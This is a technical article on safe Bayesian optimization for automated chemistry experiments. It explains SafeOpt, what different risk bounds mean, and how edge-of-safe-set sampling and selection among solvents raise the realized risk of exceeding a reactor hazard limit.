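# Why automated experiments gather at the edge of the estimated safe set, and what this does to their risk bounds

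## How a safe optimizer chooses experiments and what its risk bound says

Bayesian optimization is a method for finding the best settings of a process when every trial takes time or money and no formula links the settings to the result. A statistical model predicts the outcome of untried settings, a rule picks the most useful settings to try next, and the result updates the model. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back at least to work by Kushner in 1964 and notes that Google's optimization service Vizier, which uses the method, has tuned more than 70 million problems.

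In chemistry and materials science, the method often chooses the experiments in self-driving laboratories, where machines carry them out and measure the results. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) gives the early example of ARES, a system that grew carbon nanotubes, measured them with laser light during growth and used a planning program to choose the next growth conditions.

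Some conditions in such a laboratory are dangerous, so safe Bayesian optimization restricts the software to conditions that a second model classifies as safe. It usually comes with a risk bound, such as "at most 2% per experiment". At least four different statements are called risk bounds, so judging the 2% requires knowing how the optimizer chooses experiments and what the figure refers to. Below, a query is one experiment chosen by the optimizer, and a campaign is the whole sequence of queries made toward one goal.

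### Predicting an untried experiment

The usual prediction model is a Gaussian process. For every untried condition it gives a mean, which is the best guess of the result, and a standard deviation, which measures how far off that guess may be. Before any data come in, the model treats the unknown function as a random draw from a large family of curves. Both the mean and the standard deviation depend on the kernel, a formula that sets how strongly the values at any two conditions are correlated. The kernel's length scale sets how close two conditions must be for their results to be similar, so a longer length scale assumes a smoother response, with slower changes from one condition to the next.

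Suppose the chemist has results $y$ from $n$ experiments with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Let $K$ hold the kernel values between all pairs of past conditions, and $k(x)$ the kernel values between the new condition $x$ and each past one. With a prior mean of zero, the prediction is

$$\mu(x) = k(x)^T (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad s^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x)^T (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k(x).$$

For example, suppose a chemist expects a yield of 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and uses a common bell-shaped kernel with a length scale of 10 °C. One almost noise-free run at 60 °C gives 80%. At 65 °C the model then predicts 78% with a standard deviation of 9 points. At 80 °C the run has little influence, and the prediction falls back to 63% with a standard deviation of nearly 20. The second formula does not contain $y$, so as long as the kernel settings stay fixed, the standard deviation depends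 on where the past experiments were and not on their results. A surprising result therefore does not widen it.

A scoring rule, called the acquisition function, uses these pairs of numbers to choose the next condition. The best known is expected improvement, the average amount by which a condition would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. In the example it is 2.7 points at 65 °C and 2.1 points at 80 °C. The hotter condition has a much lower predicted yield but scores almost as well because its prediction is more uncertain. Another common rule adds a fixed number of standard deviations to the mean and selects the condition with the highest total. With two standard deviations, that is 80 °C, at 102% yield. The total can exceed 100% because a plain Gaussian process has no built-in ceiling. With either rule, the optimizer balances predicted yield against uncertainty,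 runs the highest-scoring condition, refits the model and repeats.

### Known and learned constraints

Some constraints on an experiment are known in advance and need no statistical model. *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* (Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues, 2022) separates these from constraints that only experiments reveal. For example, a reaction cannot run hotter than its solvent's boiling point, so the permitted range might be 10 to 100 °C in water but only 10 to 66 °C in tetrahydrofuran. Two liquids must fit into the vessel together, and chemists may rule out some combinations of reagents for safety. A short program can check a proposed condition against such constraints before the experiment, so the optimizer searches only the conditions that satisfy them. *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (Gelbart, Snoek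 and Adams) gives the example of reagents that explode when combined. Nobody wants to find that boundary by experiment, so the chemist supplies it as a noise-free yes-or-no function.

A learned constraint has no known function that gives its value at an untried condition, so the optimizer must infer that value from noisy measurements at other conditions. Gelbart and colleagues model the constraint and the objective with separate Gaussian processes.

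Learning a constraint does not by itself make the search safe. For example, a low-calorie cookie recipe may have to please 95% of tasters, but only the final recipe has to pass, and a few bad cookies along the way do no harm. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reserve the word "safe" for a stricter setting, in which every violation during the search counts as damage, as a dangerous reaction would, and the optimizer should avoid all violations with high probability.

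### The running example

The calculations from here on use an invented example. A chemist runs a heat-releasing (exothermic) reaction by slowly feeding one reactant into a cooled vessel that already holds the other. Stopping the feed stops the heat as long as the fed reactant is used up as fast as it arrives. If it arrives faster, it accumulates, and if the cooling then fails, the accumulated reactant can still react with nothing to remove the heat.

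The hazard quantity is the peak temperature that the mixture would reach in that event. A simple estimate adds the temperature rise that the unreleased heat would cause to the process temperature. If the process runs at 80 °C, a full batch could heat itself by 150 °C, and 40% of that heat is still unreleased at the worst moment, the estimated peak is 80 + 0.4 × 150 = 140 °C. The chemist can calculate this peak after a run from measurements of heat release, so every query adds a data point without anyone switching off the cooling.

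The hazard limit is 150 °C, and a violation is a query whose true peak temperature is above it. A violation becomes an accident only if the cooling fails during that run, because with working cooling the mixture never gets near 150 °C.

Vessel volume and boiling point are known constraints here. The peak temperature depends on feed rate, process temperature and concentration in ways nobody has worked out for this reaction, so the limit on it is a learned constraint. The safety model is a Gaussian process that predicts the peak temperature of untried conditions with a standard deviation of 5 °C. Its confidence band, the range meant to contain the true value, extends two standard deviations to either side of the prediction. The optimizer accepts a condition if the prediction plus two standard deviations is at most 150 °C, which means a prediction of 140 °C or less. The accepted conditions make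 up the estimated safe set. Its edge lies at a predicted 140 °C, and a query at or near that edge is an edge query.

### One round of SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the procedure on which many later safe optimizers build. The optimizer looks for the maximum of a function and must never try a point where that same function falls below a threshold. One application was spinal cord therapy, using data from electrical stimulation of injured rats, where the goal was a strong muscle response and the harm was a response below the threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the procedure to safety functions separate from the objective, which the chemical example requires.

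In both papers, a safety function must stay above a threshold, whereas a peak temperature must stay below one. Subtracting the peak from 150 °C gives a safety margin that must not fall below zero. The lower bound of this margin is at or above zero exactly when the upper end of the temperature band is at or below 150 °C.

Fixing the standard deviation at 5 °C keeps later arithmetic simple, but SafeOpt relies on a standard deviation that is small near past experiments and large far from them. The table therefore uses a varying standard deviation. It shows five feed rates at the start of a round, with the bands for peak temperature and for the objective (product per hour).

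| Feed rate (g/min) | Predicted peak (°C) | Band for the peak (°C) | Band for product per hour (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112 | 110–114 | 39–41 |
| 3 | 119 | 115–123 | 56–60 |
| 4 | 127 | 119–135 | 68–80 |
| 5 | 135 | 123–147 | 73–97 |
| 6 | 143 | 127–159 | 75–115 |

To start, the procedure needs a seed set of at least one condition already established as safe. Here the chemist has supplied the two slowest feeds, and SafeOpt assumes that both are safe.

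The estimated safe set contains the feeds from 2 to 5 g/min, because the upper end of each band is at or below the 150 °C limit. The feed of 6 g/min is excluded because its band reaches 159 °C, although its predicted temperature is below the limit. The original form of SafeOpt instead uses a Lipschitz constant, a known upper limit on how steeply the function can change. A condition counts as safe if it is so close to an accepted one that the function cannot reach the threshold between them. Sui and colleagues also describe a variant that accepts a condition based on its band, as in the table. Berkenkamp and colleagues drop the Lipschitz constant in practice, because a wrong one can make the search overcautious or let unsafe conditions through.

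The algorithm looks within the safe set for feeds that could be the optimum. The band for 5 g/min has a lower bound of 73 g per hour, and no other accepted feed has a higher lower bound. If the bands are right, any feed with an upper bound below 73 g per hour cannot be the optimum, which rules out 2 and 3 g/min and leaves 4 and 5.

A second group holds the candidates for enlarging the safe set, which Berkenkamp and colleagues call expanders. For each condition in the safe set, the algorithm takes the coolest temperature in the band as the result and checks whether any condition outside the set would then become acceptable. If the peak can rise by at most 20 °C per g/min, a result of 123 °C at 5 g/min would put the peak at 6 g/min at 143 °C or less, which is acceptable, so 5 g/min is an expander. A result of 119 °C at 4 g/min would only limit the peak at 6 g/min to 119 + 2 × 20 = 159 °C, which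 is too hot, so 4 g/min is not an expander.

SafeOpt pools both groups and runs the condition with the widest band. Here that is 5 g/min, whose temperature and output bands are both wider than those of 4 g/min. With several functions, Berkenkamp and colleagues compare band widths across all of them and suggest rescaling first if the units differ. The measured peak from the run updates both models, the bands narrow, and the next round begins.

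So the first choice in this example is the accepted condition closest to the limit, which is ordinary behaviour. Berkenkamp and colleagues observe that, with many common kernels, the most uncertain points typically lie on the boundary of the safe set, and that early rounds consist almost entirely of exploration there. In their test on a small four-rotor drone, the algorithm began with settings close to the initial controller, then moved outward to enlarge the safe region, and finally refined the best settings on a finer grid. None of its 30 in-flight evaluations used an unsafe setting.

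SafeOpt eventually finds the best condition it can reach from the seed set. If a safe condition lies beyond a stretch of unsafe ones, SafeOpt will never certify it, however good it is.

Other safe optimizers keep the safe set but choose experiments from it differently. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) gives a general form in which the next query is the point in the estimated safe set with the highest acquisition score. Sui and colleagues tested a rule of this type, which chose the point in the safe set with the highest optimistic value, on 100 random functions with 100 starting points each. After 100 queries, both this rule and SafeOpt had very rarely gone below the threshold, while an optimizer without a safety check had done so repeatedly. But the simpler rule sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it didn't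 query the low-scoring boundary points that would have expanded the safe set. The StageOpt algorithm in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) first expands the safe region and only then optimizes inside it.

### Four statements that go by the name of risk bound

The stated risk is a method's claimed upper limit on the probability of a violation. The realized risk is the frequency of violations among the queries the optimizer actually makes. Whether the stated risk is informative about the realized risk depends on what it is the probability of. The phrase "at most 2% per experiment" does little to clarify this, because it fits three of the four statements below. Only the second statement is about a whole campaign.

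The simplest risk bound applies to one given condition. Gelbart and colleagues write it as $\Pr(\mathcal{C}(x)) \ge 1-\delta$, where $\mathcal{C}(x)$ means that the constraint holds at $x$ and $\delta$ is the tolerated risk. This probability is easy to compute with a Gaussian process. If the predicted peak is 140 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C, the 150 °C limit is two standard deviations away, and the probability of exceeding it is 2.3%. At a predicted 135 °C, with the same standard deviation, the probability is 0.13%. The condition and the data are fixed here, and the true peak temperature is random in the sense that the data leave many curves possible, each weighted by the model. By weight, 2.3% of these curves exceed 150 °C at the condition with the predicted peak of 140 °C. Each constraint has its own $\delta$, so two limits at 2% each could give a risk of nearly 4% that at least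 one is broken.

SafeOpt's theorem is about something else, a band that is valid for all conditions and all rounds at once. Fiedler and colleagues state the requirement as

$$\mathbb{P}\left[\ell_t(x) \le f(x) \le u_t(x) \text{ for all } x \text{ and all } t \ge 1\right] \ge 1-\delta,$$

with $\ell_t$ and $u_t$ as the lower and upper ends of the band in round $t$. They stress that the true function $f$ is fixed here. The randomness sits in the data, above all in the measurement noise. To picture it, imagine the same campaign repeated many times on the same reaction with fresh noise each time. With $\delta$ at 2%, at least 98% of the repeats have a band that never misses anywhere, and a campaign with such a band contains no violation at all. The remaining campaigns may contain one violation or several. This is how Sui and colleagues arrive at their guarantee that all queries together are safe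 with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that their assumptions about smoothness and noise hold.

A band that must contain a curve at all conditions and in all rounds has to be wider than one for a single condition, because the curve can stay inside at nearly every condition and still leave somewhere. SafeOpt computes the multiplier on the standard deviation from the smoothness of the function, how much past queries could have revealed about it, and the chosen $\delta$. Many implementations use a constant such as 2 instead. Berkenkamp and colleagues remark that a constant roughly corresponds to bounding the probability of failure per iteration, not over all iterations. The acceptance rule in the running example uses a constant multiplier.

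Coverage is the share of points at which the true value lies within the safety model's bound. A coverage guarantee for a randomly drawn condition usually comes from split conformal prediction, which does not need the model's standard deviation to be right. The chemist sets aside, say, 99 randomly chosen conditions that were not used to fit the model, measures them and records how much each true peak exceeded its prediction. For a target of 98%, she sorts these errors and takes the second largest as her margin. If the margin is 11 °C, she accepts conditions with a predicted peak of up to 139 °C.

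If a new condition comes from the same random source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, and only two of those places lie above the margin. The resulting 2% is an average over random draws of both the conditions set aside and the new one, so the model can do much worse in one region if it does better in others. The technique works as intended on random inputs. With a target of 90%, *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) reports coverage between 89.5% and 99.0% on held-out random inputs in all 30 runs on two benchmark problems.

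The last statement is a long-run violation rate. In a campaign of $T$ queries, the number of violations divided by $T$ stays at or near a target $\alpha$ once $T$ is large. This rate describes the one sequence of queries that took place, so it need not involve probability, though some methods attach one to allow for measurement noise. A typical way to reach the target is to use feedback, increasing a margin after each violation and reducing it a little after each safe query. Online conformal prediction works roughly this way. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) names a version of SafeOpt that Zhang and colleagues based on online conformal prediction in 2024. It describes that version's safety guarantees as distribution-free, meaning that they do not require the errors to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. The target does not restrict when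 violations occur, so at a target of 2%, a campaign of 200 queries may have four violations, all in the first ten runs.

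## Find out whether the best conditions lie at the hazard limit

Suppose the best yield occurs at conditions with a peak temperature of 110 °C, and the hazard limit is 150 °C. The optimizer may visit the edge early, but it settles 40 °C below the limit, where an error of a few degrees in the safety model does no harm. If the yield keeps rising up to the limit, the optimizer stays at the edge for the rest of the campaign, and small errors matter in every query. Anyone judging a stated risk should first find out which case applies.

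### Why output and hazard rise together

An exothermic reaction releases a fixed amount of heat per mole of product. In *Optimization of a Semi-Batch Reaction System under Safety Constraints* (1999), Ubrich, Srinivasan and colleagues simulated a reaction between substances A and B that releases 62 kJ per mole. A vessel making one mole of product an hour must therefore remove 17 watts of heat, or 34 watts if it makes two.

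The settings that speed up production also raise the hazard. The reaction rate is $k_0 e^{-E/RT} c_A c_B$, where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the concentrations, $T$ is the absolute temperature, $k_0$ and $R$ are constants, and the activation energy $E$ sets how strongly the rate responds to temperature. With the study's value of 72.5 kJ per mole, warming the mixture from 77 to 87 °C doubles the rate. Doubling both concentrations quadruples the rate and leaves less solvent per mole to absorb the heat. Feeding B faster raises its concentration and so the rate, but also increases the amount of unreacted B.

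From this unreacted material, Ubrich and colleagues calculate the peak temperature after a cooling failure:

$$T_{cf} = T + \min(N_A, N_B)\,\frac{-\Delta H}{V \rho c_p}.$$

This is the estimate from the running example, expressed in moles. $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the unreacted amounts, and the estimate uses the smaller one because the reaction stops when the scarcer reactant runs out. The fraction is the temperature rise per mole, which depends on the heat of reaction $\Delta H$, the volume $V$, the density $\rho$ and the heat capacity $c_p$.

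Process temperature is a partial exception. A hotter vessel starts closer to the limit, but B reacts sooner, so less of it accumulates. At a fixed feed rate, a higher process temperature can therefore lower the peak, up to a point.

### Which limit governs the feed

In 1999, Ubrich and colleagues studied a semi-batch reactor, the type used in the running example. They looked for the feed of B over time that leaves the least A at the end. In one simulated case, the coolant stayed at a constant temperature for 24 hours, and the only hazard limit was on the peak temperature after a cooling failure. In the other, the reaction mixture stayed at 77 °C for 30 hours. That reaction released 2.6 times as much heat per mole and the cooling was much weaker, so a second limit kept the heat released from exceeding what the cooling jacket could remove.

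| Stage | Optimal feed of B | What governs it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Maximum pump rate | Pump |
| Next (only with the mixture at constant temperature) | Keeps heat release at the most the jacket can remove | Heat-removal limit |
| After that | Keeps the calculated peak at its maximum | Cooling-failure limit |
| Once there is more B than A | Maximum pump rate, because extra B no longer changes the peak | Pump |
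| Vessel full | Zero | Volume |

So some limit determines the feed at every stage, and for part of the run it is a hazard limit. The fourth stage drops out when the total amounts of A and B are equal, as in both simulations. Following the limits also increased the share of A that reacted, from 59% with the best constant feed to 71% in the first case, and from 73% to 92% in the second.

The hazard limit was active in the first case, even though the best coolant temperature was 78 °C and the limit on the peak was 90 °C. While the feed holds the peak at its maximum, the amount of unreacted B is proportional to $T_{max} - T$, so the production rate is roughly proportional to $e^{-E/RT}(T_{max} - T)$. A hotter vessel reacts faster but can hold less unreacted B without exceeding the limit. This rate is largest when $T_{max} - T = RT^2/E$, which is about 14 °C here and gives a vessel temperature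 of 76 °C, close to the numerical result. The chemist should therefore compare the calculated peak, rather than the temperature setting, with the limit.

Ubrich and colleagues also simulated a reaction with a rate constant 20% higher than the model assumed. The feed calculated in advance left the peak below its limit, and a controller that tracked the limit raised conversion from 71% to 75%. If the real reaction is instead slower than the model, B accumulates and the same feed takes the peak past the limit, which is a safety problem.

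The group also studied a real reaction, between 2-butanol and propionic anhydride. For *Optimal Feed Profile for a Second Order Reaction in a Semi-Batch Reactor*, they measured its kinetics, calculated the best feed and verified it experimentally. In *The Use of On-line Calorimetry in the Optimisation of Isothermal Semi-Batch Reactors*, they used no kinetic model. They fed 2-butanol into the anhydride at 70 °C and set a limit of 132 °C on the calculated peak temperature. Every 8 seconds, a computer calculated how much had reacted from the heat released so far, and it ran the pump whenever the peak was more than 1 °C below the limit.

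This reaction could not reach the heat-removal limit. The initial charge of 2-butanol put the vessel practically at the cooling-failure limit from the first minute, and the run stayed there until too little reactant was left to reach that limit. Conversion was 20% higher than with the fastest constant feed that stayed within the limit.

Ubrich and colleagues conclude that the method raises productivity without any violation. But the cooling never failed during the run, so the peak temperature was calculated, and their three estimates of the conversion differed by up to about 5%. In a full vessel, an error of five percentage points in the conversion would shift the calculated peak by nearly 8 °C, far more than the 1 °C safety margin. The experiment is good evidence that the best feed follows the limit, but weaker evidence that the true peak stayed below it.

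A campaign that tries one constant feed rate per query has the same problem. The fastest constant feed in the calorimeter study touched the limit at only one moment. In the running example, the hazard quantity is the highest value over the whole run, so touching the limit once makes a query an edge query.

Industrial optimization problems can have the same form. Abel, Helbig and colleagues minimized the batch time of a strongly exothermic process while capping the temperature rise after a cooling failure (*Productivity optimization of an industrial semi-batch polymerization reactor under safety constraints*). Welz, François and colleagues describe a recipe for another polymerization that holds the temperature constant, then lets the reaction heat the vessel (*Trajectory Following for the Optimization of a Batch Polymerization Reactor*). The switching time can be adjusted so that the final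 temperature meets its limit.

### When the optimum lies inside the safe set

A hotter, faster reaction is no better if the extra heat mainly speeds up a side reaction. *Optimal Temperature and Feed-Rate Policies for Systems with Two Reactions*, by Srinivasan and Bonvin, shows when this can keep the best conditions away from the limits, for a system with one desired reaction and one side reaction.

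The best temperature always lies at some limit unless a side reaction both harms the result and has a higher activation energy than the desired reaction. For example, if a side reaction uses up a reactant but has the lower activation energy, heating speeds up production and also raises the share of material that becomes the desired product, so there is no trade-off. Even when a harmful side reaction has the higher activation energy, the best temperature may still lie at a limit.

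One example is a reversible reaction. Warming it from 20 to 50 °C speeds up product formation by about a quarter but more than doubles the rate at which the product breaks down. The best temperature is 50 °C at the start, when there is little product to lose, and then falls gradually to 20 °C. Catalyst decay can lead to a similar compromise if heat speeds up the decay more than the reaction.

A faster feed has opposing effects because it adds B but dilutes A. Srinivasan and Bonvin studied 15 generic pairs of reactions. For 12 of them, they found conditions on the reaction orders (the exponents of the concentrations in the rate formula) that guarantee that the best feed rate is at some limit, but the other three have no such guarantee. In one example, B reacts with A and also decomposes into a by-product. With a cap on the by-product, the pump runs at full speed for 1.5 hours and at an intermediate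 rate for the rest of the 20 hours. Without the cap, it would run at full speed until the vessel was full, so the interior optimum comes from the purity requirement as much as from the chemistry.

In these theorems, "limit" includes the top speed of the pump and the size of the vessel, so the best feed can lie at a limit other than the hazard limit. The proofs also assume that rates increase steadily with concentration. If too much of a reactant slows the reaction, the optimum can again lie inside the limits. Srinivasan and Bonvin see little hope of a general rule for more than two reactions.

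Even where a compromise is possible, the hazard limits may still govern most of the run. Arellano-Garcia, Barz and colleagues simulated a process in which the product slowly turns into waste, in *Real-time feasibility of nonlinear model predictive control for semi-batch reactors*. The waste reaction has a slightly higher activation energy than the desired one (53.0 against 48.9 kJ per mole), so the optimum could have been inside the limits. But for much of the first half of the batch, the temperature the reactor was calculated to reach if cooling failed was at its limit of 227 °C. After that, the actual reactor temperature stayed close to its limit of 83 °C until the final cool-down. Their objective rewarded short batches as well as product, which favours running at the limits. A campaign that maximizes purity may well behave differently.

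The same simulation shows how little error such an optimum tolerates. Running the pump at full power could still cool the reactor from 83 °C, but from 87 °C it could not stop the temperature from rising. In one test, the coolant was 3 °C warmer and the catalyst 5% more active than in the controller's model. The controller followed the optimal temperature curve without checking the safety limits, and the reactor exceeded its temperature limit.

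### A test before the campaign

Once the chemist has enough runs to fit both models, she can test on the computer whether the hazard limit is active. She finds the condition with the best predicted output in the estimated safe set, then repeats the calculation with the limit a few degrees higher, without running any of the extra conditions. If the best condition stays the same, the limit does not affect it. If the predicted output rises, performance is still improving in a direction that raises the hazard, and the optimizer will keep going to the edge of the safe set.

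If we use the midpoints of the bands in the table of feed rates, increasing the feed from 5 to 6 g/min in the running example raises the predicted output from 85 to 95 g per hour and the predicted peak from 135 to 143 °C. With the edge at a predicted 140 °C, the best accepted feed is about 5.6 g/min, which gives a predicted output of 91 g per hour. Raising the hazard limit from 150 to 151 °C moves the edge to 141 °C and adds 1.25 g per hour to that output.

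This gain per degree is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit. Let $f(x)$ be the predicted output, $h(x)$ the upper end of the band for the peak, $H$ the hazard limit and $f^*$ the best output among accepted conditions. If no other limit is active, the best condition satisfies

$$\nabla f = \lambda \nabla h, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\,(H - h(x)) = 0, \qquad \lambda = \frac{d f^*}{dH}.$$

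The first equation means that, when $\lambda$ is positive, any small change that would raise the output would also raise the hazard. The third means that either the condition lies exactly at the limit or $\lambda$ is zero. Suppose by-products made the output fall at feeds above 4.5 g/min. The best feed would then have a predicted peak of 131 °C, 9 °C below the limit, and relaxing the limit would not raise the output.

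The size of the multiplier matters too. At 1.25 g per hour per degree, staying another 5 °C away from the limit reduces output by about 6 g per hour, or 7%. With a multiplier a tenth as large, the same distance would reduce it by less than 1%.

Each hazard limit and each equipment limit has its own multiplier. If the best feed is at the pump's top speed and the peak is well below 150 °C, the hazard limit's multiplier is zero, though a faster pump could make it positive. Early in a campaign, the models are based on few runs, so a single calculation can mislead. It is better to draw perhaps a hundred pairs of plausible curves from the two Gaussian processes and repeat the calculation for each pair. If the hazard limit's multiplier is positive for most pairs, the chemist should plan for a campaign at the edge. If the results are split, the activation energies of the main and side reactions may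 help to decide.

### Going to the edge to learn where it is

The optimizer can still sample at the edge when the multiplier is zero. SafeOpt samples there to enlarge the safe set, and other acquisition rules that reward uncertainty may do the same.

This kind of edge query usually becomes rarer as the bands narrow and the safe set stops growing. If the limit is active, edge queries continue to the end, and the final recommended conditions also lie at the edge. The campaign log helps to distinguish the two kinds of query. An edge query with a mediocre predicted output and a wide band is exploration, whereas one with the best predicted output would probably have been made even if the band were narrow. Many queries are a mixture of both.

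Some methods explore the edge on purpose. BE-CBO, which Tian, Zuniga and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, introduced, is for experiments that either work or fail, with no measurement from a failed one. A group of neural networks estimates the probability $C(x)$ that condition $x$ will work, and the spread of their answers gives an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. The next experiment is the one with the highest expected improvement among all conditions with

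$$C(x) \ge 0.5 - \sigma(x).$$

BE-CBO accepts up to a 50% chance of failure where the networks agree, and an even higher chance where they disagree. The acceptance rule in the running example allows at most 2.3%.

Tian and colleagues compared BE-CBO with three other optimizers and random search on three mathematical functions and nine engineering design problems. They repeated every test from ten random starts, with 200 evaluations per run. BE-CBO was consistently among the best, although one of the others did slightly better on a beam design with 30 variables. On one of the functions, two of the others got stuck at inferior optima in the middle of the range, while BE-CBO found the true optimum in a corner. A failed experiment adds nothing to the model of the objective, but it improves the estimate of the boundary, which is how BE-CBO found larger workable regions and better designs on some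 problems.

Boundary sampling accounts for only part of this success. When Tian and colleagues replaced the neural networks with a Gaussian process, performance dropped significantly on half of the problems. But when they replaced only the sampling rule with those of two competing methods, boundary exploration was still the most robust choice.

All nine engineering problems had at least one active constraint at the optimum. This is weaker evidence for chemistry, because none of the nine is a chemical reaction and their constraints represent physical limits, such as the load at which a beam fails. Tian and colleagues point out that the optimum may lie inside the workable region when people impose the constraint themselves. A hazard limit of 150 °C is such a constraint, because the reaction still works at 151 °C. Whether such a limit is active depends on the chemistry and the objective, so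 the test above is still needed.

The method also treats failures as harmless apart from the lost evaluation. Tian and colleagues name this as a limitation, giving broken material and a motor damaged by excessive voltage as examples. In a safe campaign, each of these failures would be a violation. A safe optimizer has to learn about the boundary from runs that stay within the limit, which is easier when each run yields a number. If the chemist measures a peak of 138 °C, she knows that the limit is 12 °C away, but if she knew only that the run had worked, she would have to guess how close the limit was until something failed.

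## Work out how selection changes the stated risk

When the hazard limit is active, the optimizer repeatedly queries points with a predicted peak of about 140 °C, where the acceptance rule in the running example allows a risk of 2.3%. Whether the realized risk matches that figure depends on where the queries lie, whether the safety model's uncertainty estimates are too small, and how the optimizer chooses among candidates. These effects need different remedies, so it helps to calculate each separately.

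### Position: the edge uses the whole allowance

Suppose the safety model is exactly right, meaning that its errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 °C. A condition with a predicted peak of $m$ then has the risk

$$r(m) = \Phi\left(-\frac{150 - m}{5}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. At a predicted 140 °C this is 2.3%. At 130 °C it is 0.003%, and at 120 °C about one in a billion.

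If a campaign spread its queries evenly over predicted peaks from 100 to 140 °C, the average risk would be 0.11%, or one violation in about 940 queries. More than 95% of that risk would come from the hottest 5 °C of the range. With the same model, acceptance rule and stated risk, a campaign that stays at the edge would average one violation in 44 queries.

The stated 2.3% bound holds in both campaigns, but the realized risk is well below it in the first and equal to it in the second. A good safety record from a campaign that ran mostly cool conditions is therefore poor evidence about one that will run at the edge. With no margin left at the edge, any further error in the model adds directly to the realized risk.

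### Understated uncertainty: a fault that cool conditions hide

Suppose the true errors are 1.5 times as large as the model's estimate. The edge is still at a predicted 140 °C, because the optimizer calculates it from that estimate, but the limit is now 1.33 true standard deviations away instead of 2. The risk at the edge becomes 9.1%. If the errors are twice as large as the estimate, the risk becomes 15.9%, seven times the stated risk.

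At a predicted 120 °C, the same faults raise the risk to 0.003% and 0.13%. A chemist who tests the model with 100 runs at 120 °C and counts violations would have an 87% chance of seeing none, even if the model's errors were twice as large as stated. She might conclude that the bound is conservative, when it is wrong by a factor of seven at the conditions the optimizer will choose.

Counting violations uses little of the information in those runs. If she instead compares each measured peak with its prediction, she can quickly detect errors twice as large as the model states, because about 32 of the 100 results would fall outside the two-standard-deviation band instead of about 5. But this only works if the fault is the same everywhere. A model can be accurate among many cool runs and overconfident near the limit, where it has few data and the reaction may respond more steeply. No number of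 runs at 120 °C would reveal that, so she has to compare measurements with predictions where the optimizer samples.

The risk also depends on the shape of the error distribution. Suppose the errors have the stated standard deviation of 5 °C but follow a heavier-tailed distribution, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom. The risk at the edge hardly changes, at 2.0%, but the risk at a predicted 120 °C rises from one in a billion to about 0.1%. The very small risks stated for cool conditions are therefore much less trustworthy than the risk stated at the edge. They depend on the far tail of the bell curve, which no realistic number of experiments can check.

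### Choice among candidates: the best-looking solvent

The third effect occurs even when the stated standard deviation is correct. Suppose ten solvents are available, and the same feed rate gives the same peak temperature in each. The safety model predicts the peak for each solvent separately, with independent errors that have the stated standard deviation of 5 °C. For each solvent, the optimizer finds the fastest feed with a predicted peak of 140 °C. It then picks the solvent that seems to allow the fastest feed.

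Since the solvents are alike, only the model's errors distinguish them, and the winner is always the solvent whose peak the model underpredicts most. The largest of ten such errors averages 7.7 °C. In the first section's table of feed rates, the predicted peak rises by 8 °C for each extra g/min, so the winning solvent seems to tolerate almost 1 g/min more than the others. At that feed, the model predicts a peak of 140 °C, but the true peak averages 147.7 °C.

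A violation occurs if the largest error exceeds 10 °C. Each solvent alone has a 2.3% chance of such an error, so the chance that at least one of the ten has one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02275)^{10} = 20.6\%.$$

With two solvents the figure is 4.5%, with five 10.9%, with twenty 36.9%, and with a hundred 90%.

Selection raises the risk less when the solvents' errors are correlated. If half of the error variance is common to all ten solvents, for example because the same faulty heat measurement affects them all, the risk for the chosen one falls to about 13%. If the errors are identical, it returns to 2.3%. Neighbouring feed rates in one solvent usually have nearly the same error, so a grid of a thousand feed rates raises the risk less than a thousand independent candidates would. The increase is largest when the choice includes separate categories, such as solvents or catalysts, or widely separated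 settings.

Selection raises the risk only if it also favours low predicted peaks. If the chemist picked the cheapest solvent and ran it at its own edge, the risk would stay at 2.3%, because a solvent's price is unrelated to the model's error. Maximizing the feed rate raises the risk because the safety model allows a faster feed when it underestimates the peak.

Selection raises the risk more when the size of the model's errors varies between solvents. Suppose the model's stated standard deviation is 5 °C for all ten solvents, but the true value is 10 °C for five of them and 2.5 °C for the rest. A solvent chosen at random and run at its edge would have a 7.9% risk. The optimizer picks one of the five poorly modelled solvents about nine times in ten, because only they can look much better than they are. The risk for the solvent it chooses is about 58%.

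The following table combines the three effects, with the same standard deviation for every solvent.

| True standard deviation | Predicted 120 °C | Edge, one fixed solvent | Edge, best-looking of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C, as stated | one in a billion | 2.3% | 20.6% |
| 7.5 °C | 0.003% | 9.1% | 61.6% |
| 10 °C | 0.13% | 15.9% | 82.2% |

Heavy tails barely raise the chance of a violation here, but they make violations much larger. The chosen solvent has a 0.03% chance of exceeding the limit by more than 10 °C with bell-shaped errors, and about a 3% chance with the t-distribution above. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves a more general result for a measure that equals the true goal plus an error. Bell-shaped errors only weaken the link between the measure and the goal among the highest scores. If the error has a power-law tail heavier than the goal's,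 the link can reverse, so that the highest scores go with worse true values.

### Which bounds still hold for the chosen condition

A bound that holds for all conditions at once also holds for the one the optimizer chooses, whatever rule it uses. A bound for one fixed condition does not account for the comparison with the others. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, make this distinction for decisions whose costs a model estimates from data. They point out that a bound for a fixed decision does not limit the probability of being too optimistic about the decision the optimizer selects. In the solvent example, each solvent's true peak has a 2.3% chance of lying above its band, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 20.6%.

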